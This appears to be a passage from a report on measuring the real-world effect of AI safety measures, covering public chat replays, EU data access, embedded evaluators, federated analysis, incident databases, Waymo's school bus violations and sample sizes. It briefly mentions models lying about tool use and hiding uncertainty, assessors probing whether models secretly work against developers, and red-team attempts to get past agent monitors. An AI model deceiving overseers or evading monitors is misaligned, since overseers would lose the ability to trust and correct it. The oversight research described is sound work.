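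The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average. 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so if the real rate was 20 per 100,000, the prediction could be anything from about 2 to 220. These errors were 1.86 times as large as those from replaying each model's own private traffic. Because the rates varied by a factor of ten thousand, predictions from WildChat can still be used to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but a single prediction is far too imprecise to show whether a filter halved the rate.

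Comparing two versions of a model on the same chats should work better, because shared errors cancel out. The study offers some support for this. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On WildChat, GPT-5.1 also used search as a calculator about as often as it did in real use. But with a correlation of 0.57, some pairs of models come out in the wrong order, so an outsider could still conclude that a retrained model had improved when it had got worse.

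The predictions were worst for six categories of behaviour connected to tools and long tasks, such as lying about having used a tool. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 2023 nobody was asking chatbots to run hour-long tasks in the background.

An outsider also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader could. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error when a model concealed its uncertainty.

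Public chats can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and both methods ranked those models in almost the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and may share any such preference.

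### What public chats cannot show

An outsider could build a record that the company doesn't control by sending the same WildChat messages to a chatbot every month and scoring the replies with the same grader. Suppose 40 of 100,000 replies are flagged in May and 20 in June. A change in users can't explain the drop, because the messages are the same. But the researcher has to start before the safety measure is introduced, and can't tell a new filter from an unannounced model update. The API may also have different safeguards from the app.

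This would still estimate only how the chatbot responds, not what the safeguard does for its users. The people in WildChat knew that their chats would be published, so they probably include few scammers and few people in a crisis. Their messages are also years old. If scammers have since learned to split a request into harmless-looking steps, a filter could block every scam request in WildChat and almost none of the current ones. Like any replay, the test also can't show what users do after a block.

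Users could fill part of this gap by donating their chat histories, which ChatGPT already lets them download. If a few thousand people each donated a year of chats, a researcher could follow the same people before and after a safety measure was introduced, which WildChat doesn't allow. But few people who misuse a chatbot would volunteer, and the researcher would still need the company to say which donors the measure applied to and when.

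### A right to request data in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers request private data from "very large" platforms and search engines to study the serious risks these services create. A service is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as such. The article explicitly allows research on how well a service's measures against those risks work.

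The researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it for the stated purpose. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does ask, it must suggest another way to meet the request. The researcher must publish the results free of charge, and the law gives the platform no veto over them.

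These terms suit an evaluation of a safety measure because the researcher chooses the question and can ask for test groups, daily counts or the dates of a change. But the right covers only data the platform still has, so the researcher can't get a baseline that the company deleted.

Few chatbots fall under these rules. The clearest case is Grok's account on X, because X is a designated platform. A researcher could ask X for daily image counts, split by free and paying users, to see what the January 2026 restrictions achieved. Grok's own website and app are a separate service, so a request to X might not cover the data needed to tell whether image generation moved there.

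ChatGPT's status is less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the Commission was still assessing in early 2026 whether to designate it. Because the figure concerns search, a designation might leave out ordinary conversations, including most of those about suicide or delusions.

The procedure for private data has been in use only since 29 October 2025, and researchers' access to data on Grok has so far been poor. X refused the Delft researchers' request, and nobody has published the daily image counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is a separate right under Article 40.

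### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. These evaluators could in principle use every record needed for an evaluation, but what they can do in practice depends on their contracts with the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun working with employee-like access. The company argues that publishing some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment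 teams do.

Anthropic restricts access to users' conversations even among its own staff. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might therefore see when a filter changed but not the chats from before and after the change.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and two of the assessors published their own accounts of the terms.

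| Assessor | Question | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Model versions saved during training, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error? | Saved model versions, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run |
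| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How good are OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception? | Selected tests, transcripts from training and tests, safety documents |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What can a model's internals show about problems in training? | Model internals |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The records in the table do not include logs of the public's conversations with ChatGPT. Apollo has access to records of training interventions, which are similar to a change log but cover training rather than a product's filters, prompts and age limits. The agreements could therefore help someone judge whether a change in training made a model less deceptive, but they would not help much in judging the October 2025 update to ChatGPT, which concerned conversations with the public.

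The assessors differ in how much they control and how long they stay. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can request more access during their six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, the longest stated for any of the assessors.

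With such access, METR has so far published reviews of companies' risk reports, tests of models before release, and attempts to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. At each company, testers spent three weeks on these attempts and found several new weaknesses. These findings help fix a monitoring system, but they don't show how much misbehaviour it prevents in ordinary use. To measure that, the testers would have needed to know how often agents misbehaved before the system existed, or in a comparison group without it.

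### Conditions for access

Evaluators had set out what they wanted before any of these agreements existed. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter with dozens of signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it asked for the following:

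- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors have;
- direct access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company.

OpenAI's programme meets the last of these conditions and part of the second, since Transluce can raise concerns with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It doesn't meet the first. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

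Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

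Assessors can judge a safety measure much better if they have access to staff and their messages, because change logs are often incomplete. Suppose a filter was down for two days in June and the only record of this is an exchange between two engineers. An assessor who never sees that exchange would assume the filter was on for those two days, and would underestimate its effect when it is running.

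Money can also limit independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

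### Who decides what the public may read

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

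A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White (2026) conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

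The concern about helping competitors is reasonable for research methods, but weaker for most of the figures that an evaluation of a safety measure would publish, such as the rate of harmful replies before and after, the number of conversations and the margin of error. A filter's exact threshold could help attackers, but readers don't need it to judge the result. Before anyone knows the result, companies could agree on a list of figures that they will never redact.

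OpenAI's agreements are similar but add other restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms don't allow redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's safety committee will receive the full findings.

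Both assessors can tell readers when these limits affect their conclusions. This helps protect readers from a misleadingly tidy report, but it doesn't give them the missing evidence. Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

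*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit. But delaying an estimate of what a filter achieved protects nobody, and the company may have replaced the filter by the time the estimate is published.

### Sending the analysis to the data

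Embedded assessors work in one company at a time, so they can't easily see harm that moves to another. American medicines regulation offers a model for studying many organisations without collecting their records in one place. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for monitoring drugs in use. The result, Sentinel, relies on health insurers and hospital systems that keep their own patient records. An analysis works like this:

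1. Each organisation converts a copy of its records into the same tables, with the same names and codes for prescriptions, diagnoses and periods of insurance.
2. A coordinating centre writes one program for the FDA's question and sends it to all of them.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and checks the output.
4. The centre receives totals or other summaries, not patients' full records, and combines them.

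The exposure is the time each patient was insured. A patient with no recorded hospital stay during that time probably wasn't in hospital, but someone who has left the insurer may have been treated without it appearing in the records.

Common tables don't guarantee a correct answer. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, without adjusting for differences between the patients, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. In 2014, an FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients that did adjust for such differences found 28% more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, though fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. A query about a chatbot's filter would have the same problem if it returned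 only two totals, so it should at least break them down by user tier, region and age of account.

A version of Sentinel for AI could detect displacement, which no single company can see. Suppose company A switches on a scam filter on 1 June and three companies run the same query:

| | Flagged replies in May | Flagged replies in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (new filter) | 4,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
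| Company B | 1,000 | 1,800 | +800 |
| Company C | 500 | 900 | +400 |
| Total | 5,500 | 4,700 | −800 |

Company A would report that it had halved the problem, but the total fell by only 15%. The totals don't prove that A's scammers moved to B and C, because both companies may have grown. The query should therefore also return a count of all replies and the figures for earlier months.

### What AI companies would need

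The first step is a common format for the records. OpenTelemetry could be a starting point, but it lacks fields for safeguards and test groups. Companies would have to agree on those fields and on a standard form for change logs.

They would also need a common definition of harm. Insurers already use standard diagnosis codes, but each AI company has its own rules for what counts as a harmful reply. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of evaluations in general that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. The coordinating centre could send a grading model with the query, so that the same model scores every company's conversations. Staff at each company would then check a sample by hand.

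Someone must also have the authority to ask questions of the records. The FDA chooses Sentinel's questions and pays for the system under a mandate from Congress. AI companies have so far made narrower promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for example, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they didn't commit to all answering the same question about their users in the same way.

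Even a faithful copy of Sentinel would hold less information about harm, because a chatbot company's records usually end with the conversation, while an insurer's records show that a patient went to hospital. To measure fraud victims' losses, the network would have to include banks, which could run a query on their own records. The coordinating centre could then compare the dates and regions of the losses with changes in the AI companies' safety measures, though it could detect only a measure with a large effect on total fraud.

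Finally, outsiders would have to trust that each company ran the query on all its records. A company could leave out a product or a week of logs, and the totals would still look normal. An embedded assessor could check this by comparing the number of conversations in the tables with billing records and confirming that the company ran the program the centre sent.

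## What can incident reports show about a safety measure?

People who can't see a company's records can still collect reports of harm from newspapers, victims and public bodies in an incident database. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group the news reports about each one. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find cases in news articles. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

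It is tempting to count the incidents before and after a safety measure and treat the difference as its effect. But the count depends on three things:

expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm that gets reported

Suppose a measure halves the harm per conversation while use doubles and journalists become 1.5 times as likely to report each case. The number of reports rises by half (0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5), even though the measure worked. If journalists lose interest instead, reports can fall even if the measure does nothing.

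Late reports cause another error. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. Someone who evaluates a measure three months after it starts will find few incidents from those months, partly because many haven't been reported yet. The delay varies by type of harm. Since 2021, the typical delay for deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) has been one day.

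### Press reports against compulsory ones

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press reports against a fuller record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and, each year, how many miles the cars drove themselves. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving cases in the AI Incident Database, month by month. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

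The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's press-based counts by two months to allow for late coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

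κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

This comparison puts the database at a slight disadvantage. It had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the method puts such months in a phase that the collision series never enters. The two series agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. The database also covers incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars supervised by a human, while California's record includes collisions too minor for newspapers to report. The press may be good at finding the worst crashes, but its monthly counts clearly can't substitute for the number of collisions.

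Incident counts based on press reports can badly mislead someone judging a safety measure. In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Cruise's reported collisions in California then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the press-based count rose because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

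Even the collision reports don't show that Cruise's cars became safer, because the cars had stopped driving. Incident counts need to be compared with miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million self-driven miles, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by an estimated 0.023 per million miles each month. Over four years, that would add up to a fall of about 1.1 per million miles, or about two-thirds of the average rate.

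Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than greater danger per mile. This is plausible, but if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least as strong as theirs about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). They also calculate their rate by dividing incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

### Seventeen events and no detectable effect

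The same paper tested whether particular events changed the number of incidents. For self-driving cars, the researchers chose 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and compared the average number of incidents in the six months before each event with the average in the six months after. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

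Companies may respond to crashes so quickly that the six months after a crash reflect both the crash itself and the company's response. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. A before-and-after comparison would therefore use the same time windows for the crash and the suspension and produce the same estimate for both, so it can't separate their effects.

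A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents to detect an effect. The database recorded about 0.6 a month, or roughly four in six months. If a measure prevented every incident, there would typically be four in the six months before it and none in the six months after, a split that chance alone produces one time in sixteen. After correcting for 17 tests, even this result would probably not have been statistically significant. The null results are therefore not evidence that regulation or suspensions don't work.

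### The apparent success of a TikTok policy

For deepfakes, the researchers tested 22 laws, policies and other events by comparing the three months before each one with the three months after. TikTok's August 2020 policy update stood out, with the researchers' risk score falling by 1.78 standard deviations afterwards (adjusted p = 0.002). They conclude that early action by platforms "reduced risk significantly".

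The evidence for this is very weak. The database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each three-month window probably contained one incident or none. The size of the fall comes from how the score is calculated. The score is the logarithm of the observed number of incidents minus the logarithm of the number expected from the popularity of deepfake software and from web searches. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to substitute another number for a month with no incidents, and that choice can change the score a lot. Several such months in a row also get nearly the same score, which can make their average appear far more precise in a statistical test than it is.

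The timing is wrong too. The paper's own analysis of the whole series finds a low period, labeled "COVID-era suppression" in one version, that began in July 2020, a month before the policy. The swing was not unusual either. After Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to build deepfake detectors, the score rose by 1.77 standard deviations (adjusted p = 0.006). A contest is unlikely to have made deepfakes so much more harmful, so the score probably often moved this much by itself.

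Comparing two short averages also fails to account for any existing trend, which an interrupted time series would try to project. The researchers recognise this when the result is unfavourable. When risk rose after two groups of measures, in early 2020 and early 2022, they considered the rise consistent with an existing upward trend. They also warn that their tests describe only what happened around each date, but they ignore this caution in their conclusion about TikTok. A proper test of the policy would compare incidents on TikTok with those on other platforms, but the world's press reported fewer than one incident a month, too few for this comparison.

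### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Incident reports are much more useful when someone records nearly every case, in the same way before and after the change. This happened by luck in Austin, Texas, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024 to catch drivers who fail to stop.

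At first, nobody at Austin ISD had noticed a problem with Waymo. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's police reviewed camera footage after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. The cameras had been running all along, so the police could also count earlier violations. If the district had relied on complaints from bus drivers, the violations would have seemed to begin when people started looking for them.

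Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars were designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. New software, released on 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way.

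| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | Austin's school year begins |
| Mid-September | Most Waymo cars receive the faulty software |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the first 19 violations in Austin |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus times |
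| 1 December | First known violation in Austin after the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January 2026 | Four more violations, making 24 |
| 14 January | Another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route |
| 23 January | A second federal agency, the NTSB, opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA starts to review whether the fix was adequate |

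FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives the dates of the first 19 violations, and its *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the dates of the last four. Counts differ slightly between sources. Education Week (2026), which gives the start date of the NTSB's investigation, reports 23 violations.

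The recall date is misleading as a start date for the measure. A software recall doesn't require owners to bring in their cars, and Waymo had finished installing the fix more than three weeks before it filed the paperwork. An analyst who took the recall date, 10 December, as the start would wrongly count the 1 December violation as happening before the fix. The district listed the November update and the December recall separately, as if they were two fixes, but the recall report describes only one.

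Counting violations from the start of the rollout is just as misleading. Austin ISD (2025), the school district, said in its letter of 20 November that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But all five happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software. We would need to know which version each car was running to tell whether the fix failed in those cases.

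### Did the fix reduce the violations?

The violations in December and January show that the fix was incomplete, though it may still have had some effect. Waymo said in January, "We have seen material improvement in our performance since our software update." Koopman, who quotes this statement in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, was unimpressed. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it was true.

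The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November. It counted five in the roughly five school weeks between the end of the rollout and 12 January, excluding the holidays, so the rate fell by a third, to about one a week. But the old rate would produce seven or eight violations in five weeks on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance.

The missing figure is the exposure, here the number of times a Waymo encountered a stopped school bus with its signals on. Suppose there were 3,800 such encounters before the fix, so that the 19 violations were 5 per 1,000 encounters. If there were 2,500 encounters afterwards, the five later violations were 2 per 1,000, a 60% drop. If there were only 1,000, the rate didn't change. Total miles would be a poor substitute, because most of them are nowhere near a school bus.

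Waymo probably has this figure or could calculate it. According to its recall report, engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, but the report gives no rates. An analyst could sort encounters by software version and compare the periods before the faulty release, during the fault, and after the fix. The district might be able to estimate the figure independently by checking a sample of its footage for Waymos that stopped correctly.

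Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the same figure. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of drivers ticketed in the autumn term didn't get a second ticket that term. But one person seldom meets a stopped school bus, so most would have avoided a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first. Waymo's fleet meets stopped buses far more often, and the district counted the whole fleet as one offender. Human drivers are also a low standard, since the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

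### One violation explained in detail

A single incident report, properly investigated, can show why a safety measure failed, which a rate cannot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, published a preliminary account of a violation that occurred on 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

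The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

This fault differs from the one in the recall report, where the car drove on because its software treated it as being in the way. The November fix could have removed that fault completely without preventing this violation. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the original fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, so several of Austin's first 19 violations probably had other causes. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the original fault occurs, which engineers need to know to check their repair, and also how often a Waymo illegally passes a bus for any reason, because children are at risk whatever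 the cause.

### What federal investigators have found since

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is also still investigating.

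NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but this shows little about the fix without more numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total isn't public. The period after the fix was also much longer than the period before it. Suppose Waymo's cars committed four violations a week in the 13 school weeks before the fix and two a week in the 35 school weeks after it. There would be 52 violations before the fix and 70 after, so most would come after it even though the weekly rate had halved.

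According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo replied that it had made major improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. Excluding the summer holidays, that period covers about twenty school weeks. At January's rate of one violation a week, Waymo would have received about twenty citations in Austin alone. If the district kept checking its footage and issuing tickets as before, Waymo's cars had very probably improved.

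It is less clear that the November 2025 fix was responsible, because Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December and may have changed its software or the instructions to its remote assistants since. A citation also requires someone to catch the violation, so the absence of citations is little evidence of how the cars behave where buses have no cameras.

### What the new reporting laws collect

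Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. In principle, this could end the reliance on journalists for incident records, as California's collision rule does for self-driving cars. To be useful for judging a safety measure, the reports would also need to include how much the system was used and the date and version of the safeguards in use.

| Law | What companies must report | Exposure | Safeguard's date and version | Status |
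|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No | Not specified | High-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | No | Partly, under the voluntary code of practice | Duty began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No | No | Took effect in January 2026 |
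| California's SB 243 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services by companion chatbots | No | Description of procedures only | Reports due from July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European code of practice asks for the most detail about safeguards. Companies that sign it agree to name the model involved, give the dates of the incident and explain how any safeguards failed or how someone got around them. That would help an investigator examine a chatbot incident the way the NTSB examined the Waymo incident. But these reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often the same safeguard worked.

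SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the developers of the most powerful models and concern extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that leads to a death. These events should be so rare that nobody could estimate a rate from them, even with perfect exposure figures. A report also has to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. The authorities can learn of a new danger from these reports, which is a good reason to require them, but the reports won't show whether a filter reduced everyday harm.

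Of these laws, only SB 243 will produce a regular count from ordinary use. Operators of companion chatbots must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Like a count of declined requests, this number is hard to interpret by itself. If referrals double, the chatbot may have twice as many users, the same users may be in greater distress, or a new detector may catch cases that the old one missed. Reporting the number of users each month and the date of every change to the detector would make these explanations much easier to tell apart.

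Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend its reporting duty to all types of incidents and to record details of the system involved, such as its size, its training data and whether anyone had audited it before release. More reports would make the counts less dependent on the press. But a Waymo report with all those details would still not include how many school buses the cars had stopped for.

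## Why are such analyses so rarely done?

Published estimates of what a safety measure achieved in a deployed AI system are hard to find, even though Waymo could probably work out how often its cars meet a stopped school bus, and chatbot companies can certainly count their conversations.

### How rare they are

On 6 December 2026, five searches of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, found no estimate by an AI company of the causal effect of its own chatbot safeguard. Two searches combined a statistical design with a type of measure, such as "interrupted time series" with chatbot safeguards. The others were about the limits on Grok, Character.AI's ban on under-18s, and ChatGPT's updates and safety routing. All five covered only the first results for each query and only papers from June 2025 onwards. They left out medical databases, news and companies' own websites, so such estimates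 may well exist elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-5.1 were randomised comparisons of two models with real users, though most of the tests were too small to give a clear answer.

The searches did find studies of related questions:

- *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. A filter reduced how many offensive comments people saw but had no detectable effect on what they wrote or how often they visited.
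- *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) evaluates warnings about child abuse material on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with anonymising software. An interrupted time series found no clear change in how often people triggered a warning once the campaign began.
- *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026) examines how such a ban affected Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.
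- *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies an interrupted time series to Reddit posts about AI companions around the release of GPT-5. Posts reacting to model changes jumped, but the study measures what people discussed, not whether anyone came to harm.

Researchers know the methods and use them when they can get the data, but AI companies publish little of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and use and impact after release were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 index rewrote many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

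One of the index's questions is whether a company evaluates and discloses the impact of the safety measures it builds into a model. A company could apparently satisfy this with pre-release tests alone, so a good score wouldn't show that anyone had measured the effect on real users.

### Is the harm too rare to measure?

Suppose a safety measure halves the rate of harmful conversations from 10 to 5 per 100,000. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the study's power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each period is approximately

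n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005², or about 470,000 conversations. The analyst would expect about 47 harmful ones before the change and 24 after it.

For a large provider, 470,000 conversations is very few. If each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users had only one conversation a week, OpenAI would collect that many in about five minutes. It is a lot for an outsider, since WildChat took 13 months to collect a million.

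The calculation assumes that the grader is perfect and that conversations are independent of each other. Less favourable assumptions increase the number:

| Assumption | Conversations needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader, independent conversations, harm halves | 470,000 |
| Harm falls by a quarter instead of half | 2.2 million |
| Harmful conversations come in groups of five from the same user | 2.4 million |
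| The grader catches 80% of the harm and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 | 1.6 million |
| The grader catches 80% of the harm and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 | 10 million |

A large provider could analyze even ten million conversations. To reduce the cost of grading, it can first use a cheap model to screen out most of the irrelevant ones, as Anthropic did in its study of disempowerment.

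Ignoring the links between conversations can make a small study look large. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, cites a study of more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported serious psychological harm. The study can describe those conversations in detail, but for estimating how common something is among users, its sample size is closer to 19 than to 390,000.

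Outsiders can sometimes collect enough data when the harm is common and public. Fontana and colleagues found abuse in 3% of Grok's image conversations on X. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,500 independent conversations from before a safety measure and as many from after it. They analysed 50,041 conversations, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the abusive cases, so the sample is equivalent to fewer than 6,000 independent conversations. That is probably still enough, but they had no baseline from before X's restrictions.

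### Why deaths and attacks are much harder to study

These calculations concern what a model writes. Suppose instead that 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide each year, that the chatbot contributes to 2% of those deaths, and that a safety measure prevents half of that 2%. The rate falls from 10 to 9.9 per 100,000. An analyst would have to follow about 1.6 billion users for a year before the change, and the same number for a year after it, to detect this difference. Among 100 million users, the measure would save 100 lives a year, but an analyst could not detect this from the death rate.

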